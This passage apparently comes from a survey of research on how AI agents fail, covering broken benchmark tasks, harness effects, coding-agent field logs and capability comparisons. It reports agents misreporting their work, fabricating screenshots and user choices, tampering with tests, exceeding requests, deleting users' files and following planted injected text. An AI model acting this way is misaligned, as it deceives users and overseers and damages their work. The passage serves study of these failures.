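If a test rejects the right solution, a stronger model gains nothing from being more likely to find it, and may even do worse. For example, when the expected answer breaks the airline's policy, an agent that follows the policy more closely will fail more often. Kirgis and colleagues therefore looked for tasks on which more capable agents failed relatively often.

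As models improve, broken tasks make up a growing share of the remaining failures. Let B be the fraction of tasks that are broken, and suppose that agents always fail them. If f is the failure rate on sound tasks, then

share of failures from broken tasks = B / (B + (1 − B)·f)

If 5% of tasks are broken:

| Failure rate on sound tasks | Total failure rate | Share of failures from broken tasks |
|---|---|---|
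| 40% | 43% | 12% |
| 10% | 14.5% | 34% |
| 2% | 6.9% | 72% |

The model in the last row fails sound tasks one-twentieth as often as the model in the first row. But most of its remaining failures come from broken tasks, and the labels on those failures would look like weaknesses that persist as models improve. A researcher might wrongly predict that future models will have them too.

An agent can occasionally pass a broken task by guessing what the test requires, remembering it from training, or tampering with the test. The failure would then disappear from the counts even though the agent had not improved at the skill the task was meant to measure.

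Traces often contain clues that a task is broken. *Good Benchmarks* (2026), a guide for task writers, recommends running agents in batches of five and reading the failures. A task may be broken if several agents arrive at the same wrong answer, or if they all fail at something other than the intended difficulty. Neither pattern is proof, because models can share a misconception. Someone still has to compare the answers with the instructions and decide whether a careful person could have known what the test required.

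### Running the same model in another harness

Even when a task is sound, the harness can cause failures. To measure its influence, the Harbor researchers ran eight models in both Terminus-2 and the harness made by each model's developer (Codex for OpenAI, Claude Code for Anthropic and Gemini CLI for Google). Three attempts at each task on 54 benchmarks produced about 300,000 traces.

They then used a statistical model of the form

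score = baseline + model effect + harness effect + benchmark effect + error

The benchmark effect, which captures how benchmarks differ in difficulty, explains about three quarters of the variation in scores. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model effects spanned 0.451 from worst to best, 5.2 times the 0.087 spanned by the harness effects.

That ratio depends on which models and harnesses the researchers chose to compare. Their models ranged from GPT-5 nano, which is small and cheap, to Claude Opus 4.6, while all four harnesses were established products or research tools. Averaging the pass rates that Zhao and colleagues published for seven frontier models and three harnesses gives a range of 9.7 percentage points between models and 7.4 between harnesses, a ratio of only 1.3.

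Harbor's design also excludes mismatches such as Claude in Codex or GPT in Claude Code, so the results show how much the harness matters only when it suits the model or was built for general use. An average can also hide large effects on particular models. In Zhao and colleagues' study, changing the harness moved Gemini 2.5 Pro's pass rate from 19% to 40% but Kimi K2's by only two percentage points.

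The pass rate and the mix of failures can also change independently. The table uses Zhao and colleagues' category of epistemic errors, in which the agent had the information it needed but misused it. The last column is the category's share of failures multiplied by the failure rate.

| Model | Harness | Pass rate | Epistemic share of failures | Epistemic failures among all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
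| Gemini 2.5 Pro | MiniSWE | 19% | 57% | 46% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Terminus2 | 40% | 58% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | OpenHands | 35% | 57% | 37% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Terminus2 | 40% | 80% | 48% |

Gemini's pass rate doubled while its mix of failures stayed the same. Claude's pass rate rose by five points, but epistemic errors became much more common as a share of both failures and all runs. A researcher who tested an older Claude in OpenHands and a newer one in Terminus2 could see the same shift and conclude that the newer model was worse at using information. Some of the shift may be due to chance, because each percentage is based on 50 to 75 failures and these are two of the more striking cases among 21 pairings.

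### When the harness doesn't suit the model

Some mismatches stop a run before the model has really attempted the task. *Mingbird* (2026) compares harnesses for small models that run on a user's own computer. With the opencode harness, the model never used a tool in 21 of 72 runs. The agent-mini harness recorded eight runs as complete after losing its connection to the model. A test that checks only the finished files gives all of these runs a zero, the same score it gives a serious attempt that failed.

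Time limits cause a similar problem. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) reports that the weakest agents on Terminal-Bench mostly ran out of time instead of submitting wrong answers. *AgenticDataBench* (2026), which tests agents on data analysis, attributes its high rates of timeouts and exceeded step limits to a poor fit between models and harnesses. That may be right, but a weak model could also run out of time in a harness that suits it. Researchers can separate the two explanations by raising the limit and by running the model in another harness.

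*Benchmarks as Software* excludes runs that ended in infrastructure errors, such as a lost connection to the model provider, before it counts failures. These made up about 27% of all runs. Excluding them avoids blaming the agent for these errors, but it could bias the comparison if longer runs crash more often, because hard tasks would then lose more of their runs.

The harness's instructions can also contradict the task's. In AssistantBench, agents are supposed to leave the answer blank if they can't find the information, but the harness that Kapoor and colleagues used instructed them to return an answer and mark it as unsuccessful. Some models explained why they had no answer, and the benchmark scored the explanation as a wrong answer. A judge that saw only the task's instructions would record that the agent had ignored a requirement, although it had followed the harness's instructions.

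Even a change to the available tools can alter the most visible failure mode. When Li and colleagues removed some tools from their simulated shop, GPT-5's average number of tool calls per task rose from 14.9 to 20.6, partly because the model kept retrying tools that no longer existed. Its success rate on the steps of each task fell from 77% to 45%. Repetition would have become more common even though the model was the same. The new version of the shop also had new tasks, so the missing tools may not explain the whole change.

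Using one harness for every model removes some of these differences but can favour the models that work best with it. On Online Mind2Web, a web-browsing test, Kapoor and colleagues found that Claude models did better with the BrowserUse harness and OpenAI models did better with SeeAct. A comparison in either harness alone would have made one company's models look weaker at browsing.

It's therefore safer to run each model in at least two harnesses and report the failure rates separately. Broad categories may change little between harnesses. Harbor's three most common labels, for example, were the same in both. Narrower categories, such as giving up early, are more likely to change. GPT-5.4 gave up on difficult tasks more often in Terminus-2 than in Codex, which gives an agent more chances to go back and correct its work.

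## Failures observed in deployed systems

People using agents at work produce far more traces than any benchmark does. *Agentic Coding in the Wild*, by Liu, Qiu and colleagues, draws on 13 million sessions of the coding assistant GitHub Copilot from June 2026 alone, but it covers how the sessions used computing resources, not how they failed. Failures are harder to classify in such traces than in benchmark traces because nobody has written down what the right result would have been.

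### What a field trace leaves out

Without a pass/fail check, researchers need some other sign of success. Anthropic counts a Claude Code session as successful if the person achieved their goal and there is evidence of it, such as passing tests or committed code. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar et al., 2026) used a language model to rate sessions from 0 to 100. It collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who agreed to publish their logs, and 87.5% scored at least 50. But the logs may miss sessions that developers abandoned. If those made up 30% of all sessions and each scored zero, the average score would fall from 73 to 51.

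A trace also doesn't show what the user wanted. A user who corrects an agent may have found a mistake or may have only just decided what they prefer. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted or pushed back on half of all turns. A separate study, which includes sessions from an earlier release of the same dataset, found about five breakdowns per 100 turns on the command line. Both figures could be right, since one breakdown can lead to several complaints and some corrections only refine the request.

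Privacy protections remove more of the evidence. Baumann and colleagues deleted names, email addresses and passwords, and didn't collect images. Most companies don't publish their logs at all, so public datasets mainly cover enthusiasts working on open-source projects.

Some failures don't show up in user complaints. Baumann and colleagues ran a security scanner on the committed code and found 0.47 new vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines in code written almost entirely by agents, compared with 0.12 in code written entirely by people. The two groups may have worked on different kinds of software, so the agents may not account for the whole difference.

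### What developers complain about

In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined 20,574 coding sessions in code editors and on the command line, and found five breakdowns per 100 turns. They counted a breakdown only if the developer objected.

GPT-5.4 first extracted 29,896 possible failures, with quotations. A second pass rejected 46% of them, often because the model had objected to something the developer hadn't. Two people then checked 200 of the remaining 16,118 and accepted 93% of those. The table shows how GPT-5.4 labelled the failures, each of which could have more than one label.

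| Symptom | Example | All | Editor | Command line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks a stated constraint | Turns a small database change into a full migration | 38% | 32% | 49% |
| Misreads the request | Builds infinite scrolling instead of separate pages | 27% | 28% | 24% |
| Misreports its own work | Says an upload succeeded when it didn't | 23% | 20% | 27% |
| Writes faulty code | Breaks a feature that used to work | 18% | 23% | 8% |
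| Misdiagnoses the project | Blames the cache for an error in one file | 12% | 13% | 9% |
| Exceeds the request | Edits code when asked only to explain it | 10% | 12% | 8% |
| Gets a command wrong | Uses an incorrect path | 3% | 2% | 4% |

The labels for causes are less reliable. Two people chose exactly the same causes in only 65% of the cases they both labelled. The most common cause, "instruction-following failure" (36%), mostly restates the most common symptom, and in another 27% of cases the judge couldn't determine a cause from the log.

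In about 90% of the failures, the developer lost only time or trust. Eleven of the 16,118 failures did damage that was hard to reverse, such as deleting uncommitted work.

Broken constraints and misreported work made up a growing share of failures between February 2025 and April 2026. But the overall failure rate per turn fell during that period, so both could have become less common per turn. Part of that drop may come from the growing use of command-line agents, which had fewer failures per turn.

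### Claims of success that nobody challenged

Developers can object only to failures they notice. Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026) uses Claude Opus 5 to compare what agents told their users with the evidence in the trace. The paper calls an agent's report "overselling" if it would leave a reasonable user thinking the work was more complete or better tested than it was, and if the agent could easily have been accurate.

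In one mild case, an agent listed a menu link under "Verified working" although it couldn't see the page, which was behind a login. In a severe case, a tool for asking the user questions returned sixteen empty answers, and the agent made up the user's choices and saved them in a file that other agents would treat as final.

The judge found overselling in 34.7% of SWE-chat sessions, including severe cases in 1.8%. Tang and colleagues' counts imply about 3,600 cases of misreported work, in at most 18% of their sessions. The higher rate in SWE-chat may mean that developers let many false or unsupported claims pass. It may also reflect different definitions, because Transluce counts a claim the agent never checked even if it turns out to be true.

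Neither figure is a general rate for coding agents. In Transluce's own coding sessions, which had different users, tasks and models, the same judge found overselling only 5.7% of the time. Transluce chose not to measure laziness, because neglect is hard to prove from a transcript.

### Silent failures in one personal assistant

Some failures go unnoticed for weeks. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) documents 22 of them in a personal assistant that Wu built and has run continuously since March 2026. The assistant runs about 40 scheduled jobs, such as writing a digest from stored notes, and sends the results to its user by chat message. The study covers eight weeks from April to June, and in each incident the system was failing for a period while every automated check reported that it was healthy.

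Wu and Claude, which helps maintain the system, reconstructed what triggered each failure, what made it spread and what hid it. They then grouped the incidents by how the error escaped notice.

| Category | Example | Incidents | Time unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unexpected behaviour of the platform | A chat app splits long messages at an undocumented limit | 1 | Hours to weeks |
| Wrong design assumption | A program looks for a file in three wrong places and carries on without it | 4 | Days |
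| Error swallowed or stripped of detail | An alert says "HTTP 502" but not that a provider's quota has run out | 5 | Hours to days |
| Fabrication | Error messages turn into a news analysis | 4 | Hours to days |
| Skipped step or blocked diagnostic tool | A new job never runs because nobody added it to the schedule | 8 | Hours to 60 days |

The false news analysis began with a malformed character in text collected from the web, which cut short a request to a language model, and the server returned an error. A logging mistake then put the error message where the job stored its findings. When a second model looked for themes in those findings, it wrote a confident report about a "Hugging Face platform crisis" that had never happened, and the assistant sent the report to the user.

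A judge given only the last step would probably label this as fabrication and attribute it to the model. Sending log messages to a separate output was enough to prevent the failure, though a more careful model might also have recognised the error messages as errors. Wu argues that in all four fabrication incidents the model handled bad input as it had been trained to. But in one of them the call to the model had failed, and an ordinary script had filled the report with leftover headings.

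Wu reports failures that went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days. In the longest, macOS was blocking backups to an external drive. It was also blocking the diagnostic tools, which returned empty results that looked normal. The range isn't exact at either end, because the paper also describes a nine-hour outage that set off no working alarm and 67 checks that had been testing nothing for months.

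Someone reading the assistant's output discovered an estimated 70% of the failures, for example by noticing that a digest looked shallow or hadn't arrived. Wu describes the shares of some other means of discovery only as "high" or "rising". The system's 4,286 unit tests caught almost none of the failures, but the study included only incidents that the automated checks had missed. This selection also makes it unsurprising that Wu's audit system could not have fully prevented any of the first 15 incidents.

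A single system can show that such failures happen despite thousands of tests, and how they happen, but not how common they are elsewhere. No independent annotators checked the categories, and failures nobody has noticed yet are missing. An owner who read the output less closely might have found fewer failures and taken longer to find them.

Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Compound AI System Reliability*, find a similar pattern in 150 incident reports from systems that combine models with search, tools and other software. About half the incidents involved output that was wrong but passed every health check. Silent failures took an average of 4.2 days to detect, compared with 12 minutes for crashes. The categories name the part of the system where the failure began:

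| Where the failure began | Share of incidents |
|---|---|
| Retrieving documents | 25% |
| Generating text | 21% |
| Using tools | 19% |
| Coordinating the parts | 19% |
| Passing data between parts | 16% |

At least one of the reports is doubtful. It attributes lost results to a threshold that changed from 0.85 to 0.85000000000000001, but the two programming languages involved store these as the same number.

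### Chats whose users never complained

In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) looked for unreported failures in 100,000 conversations from the public WildChat collection. These are chats with GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 from 2023 and 2024 rather than runs of agents that use tools, but the study is relevant because Potts and Sudhof had to identify failures without an answer key and usually without a user complaint.

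Potts and Sudhof read samples and defined eight failure patterns. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 then labelled 1,000 conversations, compared their answers and refined the guidelines, while the researchers reviewed the results and told the models what to try next.

In the final procedure, three models first tag each conversation with signals such as "factual error" or "user expresses frustration". The judge then sees only a short report of these signals and decides whether the conversation failed, whether the user reacted and which patterns apply. On a sample of 10,000 conversations, the kappa between Opus and GPT-5.4 depended heavily on what they read:

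| What the two models read | Kappa for failure and visibility | Kappa for the patterns |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| The conversation and the signal report | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| Only the signal report | 0.84 | 0.81 |

Potts and Sudhof chose the last option because it produced the highest agreement between two models, but models that read the same short report have less to disagree about. The two models agreed much less on the signals themselves, with a kappa of 0.49 for factual errors. None of these figures measures agreement with people.

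Opus then labelled all 100,000 conversations and found a failure in 63%. The other 37% roughly correspond to "good quality" in the guidelines. Of the failures, 79% were "invisible", meaning the user gave no sign of a problem, 12% were visible and 9% were a mixture.

| Pattern | What happens | Kappa between the models |
|---|---|---|
| Walkaway | The user leaves without a solution or a complaint | 0.81 |
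| Silent mismatch | The answer is plausible but misses what the user wanted | 0.73 |
| Confidence trap | The user accepts a confident but wrong answer | 0.92 |
| Drift | The conversation moves away from the user's goal | 0.32 |
| Partial recovery | Someone corrects an error, but only in part | 0.43 |
| Death spiral | The AI repeats itself despite corrections | 0.80 |
| Contradiction unravel | The AI contradicts itself without saying so | 0.54 |
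| Mystery failure | None of the other patterns explains the failure | – |

The first three are the most common, and only ten conversations were mystery failures. (The paper gives mystery failures a kappa of 0.84, but that figure must belong to another category, since it implies one that covers about a third of the conversations.)

The 79% figure is limited evidence about users because in 63% of the conversations, the user sent only one message and so never reacted to the answer. Among longer conversations, the invisible share was 50%. A satisfied user may also leave without replying, so whether a conversation counts as a "walkaway" depends on the judge's opinion of the answer.

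Potts and Sudhof also had newer models answer 2,000 of the single messages. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%. They report that most failures were still invisible, but this was almost inevitable because no user saw the new answers.

### Field and benchmark categories compared

*Pairing Matters* (2026) sorts 1,100 failed benchmark runs by coding agents into five types. Insufficient validation accounts for 12.8%, looking for the bug in the wrong place for 11.7%, and breakdowns between the agent and its environment for 7.5%. The other 68% involve poor progress or an incorrect repair. All five types describe failures to solve a predefined problem, so they exclude cases where the agent solves it in a way the developer had ruled out, which is what developers in the field complain about most.

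The table compares the complaints Tang and colleagues studied and the incidents Wu studied with benchmark results from earlier sections. The percentages have different denominators, so they show only roughly which failures are prominent in each setting.

| Failure | In the field | In benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores a stated requirement | 38% of complaints | 15% of decisive errors in command-line runs |
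| Misreports its work | 23% of complaints | Fabrication in 26% of failed command-line runs |
| Exceeds the request | 10% of complaints | Mainly in tests designed to detect it, such as ScopeBench |
| Stays hidden for days | All but the shortest of Wu's incidents | Not possible in a short run |
| Uses a tool badly | 3% of complaints | 98% of failed SciCode runs |
| Repeats steps | Not one of the seven symptoms | 16% of MAST's labels, the most common mode |
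| Passes visible tests but fails hidden ones | No hidden tests to fail | 8% of Harbor's failed runs |

Bad tool calls and repetition may seem rare in deployed systems only because developers seldom complain about them. An agent often fixes a bad command before anyone objects. Cursor, which makes a coding agent, warns that even a corrected error stays in the agent's context and can worsen its later decisions. Silent failures also occur in benchmarks. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) examines benchmark runs in which agents produced insecure code that passed its tests.

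Other failures matter only when the agent can damage something real, which it can't do in a benchmark's disposable container. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation of a handful of reports that GPT-5.6 had deleted users' files. Most often, the user had given the agent full access without a sandbox. The model tried to change the user's home folder setting to a temporary folder, then deleted the real home folder by mistake.

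Safety benchmarks can also leave out whole types of failure. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) compares 487 public records with InjecAgent, a benchmark of 1,054 attacks on agents. Every case in InjecAgent involves an attacker, but the registry includes 92 safety failures with no attacker. Public records are also incomplete, because they contain only what someone chose to report. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) draws on two databases of public records, whose entries come largely from media reports.

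A change to the harness can also cause failures that look like the model's. Anthropic traced complaints about Claude Code to a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning. Users saw the agent forget things, repeat itself and choose odd tools. The bug had passed code reviews and unit tests. According to InfoQ (2026), it appeared only in stale sessions, and Anthropic's own staff were using different builds. A judge using MAST's list would probably have labelled these traces "loss of conversation history" and "step repetition".

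## Comparing weaker and stronger models on one set of categories

Researchers can use a benchmark to give a weaker and a stronger model the same tasks, which people rarely do at work. They can then label all the failures with one set of categories to see which types are rarer in the stronger model. Most such studies report each category's share of failures, though, so readers first have to convert the figures into rates per attempted task.

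### What a share hides

Suppose two models each attempt the same 100 tasks:

| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Failed tasks | 80 | 30 |
| Failures from malformed output | 40 | 3 |
| Failures from bad reasoning | 40 | 27 |
| Reasoning's share of failures | 50% | 90% |
| Reasoning's rate among all tasks | 40% | 27% |

The stronger model reasons badly on 13 fewer tasks, even though reasoning's share is higher. The two measures are linked by

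rate = share × overall failure rate

A failure type's rate is its share of failures multiplied by the overall failure rate. If both fall, the type's rate falls too, but if its share rises while the overall rate falls, its rate can rise or fall. The stronger model fails 30/80 as often, so a type's share would have to grow by a factor of more than 2.7 for its rate to rise. The share of reasoning failures grew by a factor of 1.8, so their rate fell.

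Even the rate understates the improvement if malformed output ends a run early. Only 60 of the weaker model's runs lasted long enough to test its reasoning, and it failed 40 of those, or 67%. The stronger model failed 27 of 97, or 28%. A rate can also rise while the underlying skill improves, because more runs last long enough to expose a different weakness.

The two sets of failures also come from different tasks. A strong model solves the easy ones, so its remaining failures come from harder tasks, which may produce a different mix whichever model attempts them. Suppose the weaker model also failed all 30 tasks that the stronger one failed:

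| Tasks | Weaker model's failures | Stronger model's failures |
|---|---|---|
| 50 that only the weaker model failed | 35 malformed, 15 reasoning | None |
| 30 that both failed | 5 malformed, 25 reasoning | 3 malformed, 27 reasoning |

On the 30 tasks that both models fail, reasoning accounts for 83% of the weaker model's failures and 90% of the stronger model's. So most of the apparent shift from 50% to 90% arises because the stronger model passes the easier tasks. Some of the 30 may also be broken tasks that no model can pass.

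### Silent stops and fabricated evidence

*WeaveBench* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 114 tasks that require both a graphical desktop and a command line, such as spotting a fault on a dashboard and correcting the server's configuration. The agents usually had to submit screenshots as evidence. The largest comparison covers 13 models and 1,968 failures from 2,200 runs.

The paper reports that for models with higher pass rates, silent stops make up a smaller share of failures and cheating a larger one. In a silent stop, the agent ends the run without handing in its work. Cheating mostly means fabricating evidence of success.

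One of its own examples fits the pattern less neatly. The agent had to lay out a circuit board and take 11 screenshots. Claude Opus 4.7 took real screenshots but left 29 spacing errors on the board. GPT-5.5 copied one screenshot and handed in the copy as a different view. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the weakest of the three, passed only 1.8% of the benchmark's tasks. When it hit a missing command, it both forged, by typing in invented results, and went silent, by skipping every screenshot.

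Fakes are easy to miss from the finished files alone, so the judge, GPT-5.5, works as an agent that opens the files and images, runs shell commands and reads the trace. It looks for nine kinds of cheating that the researchers had seen in pilot runs, such as drawing a fake screenshot with a graphics library, typing in a number that the agent should have measured, and starting a fake service that returns the expected values. A flagged run scores zero, and to flag one the judge must quote the evidence from the trace and be at least 85% confident.

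The agents' instructions banned these methods. They allowed an agent that could not take a screenshot to leave a note explaining why, and it would lose only the marks for that file.

GPT-5.5 passed 53.5% of tasks when the judge saw only the finished files, but only 33.3% with the full check. An ordinary benchmark would therefore count many of its cheating failures as successes. A weak model that fakes a screenshot will usually fail the task even without the full check.

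Li and colleagues describe the trend in shares, but their other figures allow rough estimates of rates:

| Models | Cheating's share of failures | Cheating's rate among all runs |
|---|---|---|
| All 13 | 30% | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | About 30% | About 20% |
| GPT-5.5 | 46% | About 31% |

The rates for the two named models are probably a little low, because they use each model's best pass rate while the shares combine several reasoning settings. Even so, Opus had the highest pass rate in the main comparison and apparently cheated less often than the average model. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that cheating's share rises steadily with the pass rate across all 13 models.

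The decline in silent stops is much clearer. They account for 20% of failures across the 13 models, or about 18% of runs. Among the three strongest models, they account for at most 12% of failures, or 10% of runs. GPT-5.4 nano, the smallest model, failed 95% of its runs by producing almost nothing.

The researchers also tested the two best models across four harnesses. Opus passed 41% of tasks in Claude Code but 13% in Codex, while GPT-5.5 passed 35% in Codex but 15% in Claude Code. The main failure analysis excludes these runs, so it can't show whether a model that fabricates evidence in one harness does so in another. The 13-model analysis is also limited because it mixes ordinary runs with runs in which the agent had no desktop tools. Without those tools, even the best models passed at most 3.5% of tasks, and an agent has more reason to fake a screenshot when it can't easily take one.

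The judge's errors may vary from model to model, but leniency towards its own runs probably doesn't explain the results, since GPT-5.5, the judge, had the highest cheating share of the three strongest models. The labels don't always match the cheating flags. The run with the copied screenshot scored 0.46, although a flagged run should score zero.

This is decent evidence that silent stops are rarer in stronger models, and that strong models sometimes fabricate evidence despite an explicit ban. It doesn't establish that they fabricate it in a larger share of their runs than weaker models do. The benchmark also requires far more screenshots than most work does, so the rates may not apply elsewhere.

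### Missing calls and wrong calls

In *Guardian Agent Bench* (2026), Naik, Xu and colleagues tested six models on 580 tasks, such as managing a calendar or looking up a customer's orders. Claude Sonnet 4.5 compared each agent's tool calls with a reference sequence and gave every failure one of five labels. Its verdicts matched human annotations in 56 of 60 cases.

The paper concludes that stronger models mostly fail by leaving out calls, whereas weaker ones more often choose the wrong tool or repeat a call. The table shows approximate rates for one of the three harnesses, LlamaIndex, calculated by multiplying each share by the percentage of runs with incorrect tool calls. It omits the fifth label, for bad arguments.

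| Model | Incorrect tool calls | Omission's share | Omits a call | Wrong tool | Repeats a call | Wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18% | 46% | 8% | 3% | 4% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 20% | 52% | 11% | 3% | 4% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 22% | 57% | 13% | 3% | 5% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3-Max | 24% | 40% | 10% | 4% | 7% | 1.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 25% | 55% | 14% | 3% | 6% | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 27% | 39% | 10% | 6% | 8% | 0.9% |

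Stronger models repeat calls less often. They also choose the wrong tool less often, but most of that difference comes from DeepSeek. The strongest model omits the fewest calls, although omitted calls are supposed to be a weakness of strong models. The two OpenAI models omit the most, even though one of them, GPT-OSS-120B, is among the weaker models overall. The rate of omitted calls therefore seems to depend more on the developer than on capability.

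The harness doesn't seem to explain these profiles, since each model's shares changed by only a few points across the three harnesses. But all three harnesses are general-purpose frameworks, and the tasks are short. WeaveBench shows how much more a harness can matter on long tasks.

Calls in the wrong order are rare throughout, but Naik and colleagues' results suggest that sequential reasoning is not the solved problem they describe. Claude Opus 4.5's score fell from 82 on tasks with one step to 51 on tasks with seven. The wrong-order label is also narrow, since an agent that books a meeting without checking for conflicts has omitted a call and would count as out of order only if it checked afterwards. The average task has just two steps that depend on each other, which leaves little room for ordering errors.

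### Running out of steps

Some rates need no conversion. In *WorldBench*, Ranaldi, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 1,600 office tasks in seven languages and recorded how often runs hit the 30-step limit. They also counted malformed actions and checked whether the agent had changed files the task didn't involve. The table shows five of the models.

| Model | Passed the task's checks | Hit the step limit | Malformed actions per task | Changed unrelated files |
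|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59% | 10% | 0.4 | 18% |
| Qwen-3-32B | 59% | 19% | 0.8 | 20% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 41% | 34% | 2.6 | 41% |
| Qwen-3-4B | 24% | 55% | 4.8 | 52% |
| EuroLLM-9B | 22% | 58% | 5.1 | 50% |

All three problems become much rarer as the pass rate rises. The two Qwen models are the most useful to compare because they belong to the same family and differ mainly in size.

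When the researchers gave each failed run a single label, hitting the step limit was the largest category for the smallest models, at 43% of EuroLLM-9B's failures. Wrong output was the largest category for stronger models, but they don't necessarily produce it more often. The numbers of runs that passed and that ended normally give only a range for how often each model finished with a wrong result. This was between 29% and 41% of runs for Gemini and between 14% and 35% for EuroLLM-9B. Because the ranges overlap, Gemini's rate could be higher than, lower than or equal to EuroLLM-9B's. EuroLLM-9B also had fewer chances to submit a wrong answer because it ran out of steps so often.

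Hitting the step limit is mostly a symptom of other problems. When Ranaldi and colleagues raised the limit from 30 steps to 50, the success rate rose by at most 1.9 percentage points. The agents spent most of the extra steps rereading files and making edits that didn't help.

### Failures at every level of capability

Kim, Park and colleagues, in *Why Do AI Agents Systematically Fail at Cloud Root Cause Analysis?*, found some failures that barely changed with model capability. Five models each investigated 335 outages in telecom, banking and online-market systems, making 1,675 runs in total. For every outage, the agent had to name the faulty component, when the fault occurred and why. All five models used a harness in which a controller agent plans the investigation and an executor agent writes and runs the code.

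An analysis agent running on Claude Opus 4.5 answered yes/no questions about 12 "pitfalls", or failure modes, and the researchers verified its classifications. A run can have several pitfalls. The table shows the percentage of all runs that had each of the four most common pitfalls, with the most accurate model on the left.

| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 mini | GPT-OSS-120B | Solar Pro 2 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
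|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully correct diagnosis | 12.5% | 8.4% | 6.9% | 5.7% | 3.9% |
| Misinterprets the data | 67% | 69% | 67% | 73% | 80% |
| Skips relevant evidence | 68% | 57% | 67% | 54% | 74% |
| Mistakes a symptom for the cause | 40% | 45% | 45% | 35% | 34% |
| Writes faulty code | 2% | 41% | 13% | 14% | 66% |

The first two pitfalls are common in every model. Kim and colleagues infer that they come from the shared harness, not from any one model's limitations. But the models share the same tasks, and as language models they may share weaknesses. Misinterpretation also becomes slightly rarer as accuracy improves, and none of the five models diagnosed more than one outage in eight correctly. A model that diagnosed most outages correctly might have far fewer of these problems.

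The researchers tested changes to the prompts and to the harness:

| Change | Tested on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Require explicit hypotheses about each kind of measurement | Claude Sonnet 4, 70 bank outages | The agent searched more widely but misinterpreted data about as often |
| Warn the agent about common pitfalls | Claude Sonnet 4, 70 bank outages | The agent acknowledged the warnings but made the same mistakes |
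| Let the two agents see each other's code, output and analysis | Four models, bank outages | Communication failures fell by up to 15 percentage points |
| Stop and restart the code before it runs out of memory | All models and systems | Crashes from lack of memory disappeared |

Better communication clearly helped the agents work together. It probably improved accuracy too, but the counts are tiny, and rerunning the agents without any changes might have produced similar gains. Out of about 41 diagnoses each, GPT-5 mini went from 0 correct to 2, Gemini 2.5 Pro from 1 to 3, and Solar Pro 2 from 2 to 3.

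The researchers would need to show that changing the harness reduced misinterpretation or skipped evidence to attribute those failures to it, but they report no such reduction from any of these changes. Their explanation for the failed prompts suggests that the model causes misinterpretation, since they call it a structural property of how models generate text.

Harbor's three leading models also had the same most common failure labels, but they were too close in ability to show much about how failures change with capability.

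### False claims of success

The broadest comparison covers 16 models, including several from late 2026. Lia and Dipta (2026), in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, ran them on 618 tasks in a set of simulated apps for email, payments, shopping and other everyday jobs. They then repeated the tasks with up to four hazards added:

- A friend, relative or colleague sends a message that contradicts the user's instructions.
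- Text planted in a record asks for an unrelated action.
- Someone asks for a change in an app that the task doesn't involve.
- An action returns an error that doesn't say whether it went through.

Code checks the final databases, the log of tool calls and the agent's messages, so the results don't depend on a judge. An agent makes a false claim of success if it tells the user the task is done when it isn't. This definition includes honest mistakes, so it is much broader than the fabricated evidence in WeaveBench.

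| Model | Passed without hazards | Failed runs that claim success, without hazards | False claims among all runs, without hazards | False claims among all runs, with hazards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 97% | 62% | 2% | 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93% | 71% | 5% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 92% | 85% | 6% | 49% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 91% | 67% | 6% | 21% |
| GLM-5 | 66% | 96% | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 48% | 98% | 51% | 78% |
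| Qwen3.5 122B-A10B | 33% | 97% | 65% | 83% |

Without hazards, false claims of success become far rarer as models improve, falling from 65% of all runs for the weakest model to 2% for the strongest. As a share of failed runs, they fall only from 97% to 62%, so when a strong model fails, it still usually reports success. The exact share for the strongest model, Claude Fable 5.1, is uncertain because it represents about 13 of only 21 failed runs.

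Hazards remove much of the strong models' advantage. The five strongest models made false claims in about 5% of runs without hazards and 46% of runs with them, compared with 53% and 75% for the five weakest. A forecast based on ordinary benchmark runs could therefore be far too optimistic about work where other people's messages reach the agent.

The message from a friend, relative or colleague did the most damage, and it cost stronger models a larger fraction of the tasks they had previously passed. They do not seem to be more gullible, though:

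| Average in runs with all the hazards | Five weakest models | Five strongest models |
|---|---|---|
| Agent reads the message | 56% | 96% |
| Agent follows it, among all runs | 30% | 41% |
| Agent follows it, among runs in which it read the message | 47% | 43% |

Stronger agents search more thoroughly, so they find the message more often. Once they have read it, they follow it about as often as weaker agents do. GPT-6 Astra followed the message in only 20% of the runs in which it read it, so high capability doesn't make the failure inevitable.

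Stronger models, by contrast, generally mishandle errors less often. When an error leaves the result of an action unclear, the agent should check what happened before trying again. When such an error was the only hazard, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each mishandled it in about 12% of runs, compared with 62% to 66% for the five weakest models. Claude Sonnet 5 is an exception at 78%, despite passing 83% of the tasks without hazards. About half of all mishandled runs still passed, often because the app rejected the duplicate action.

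Lia and Dipta designed the hazards themselves, and where they placed them affected how often models failed. When planted text appeared in a text message, models failed 24% of the tasks they had previously passed, compared with 4% when it appeared in an email. The direction of each trend is therefore more reliable than its size.

### Size within a family of small models

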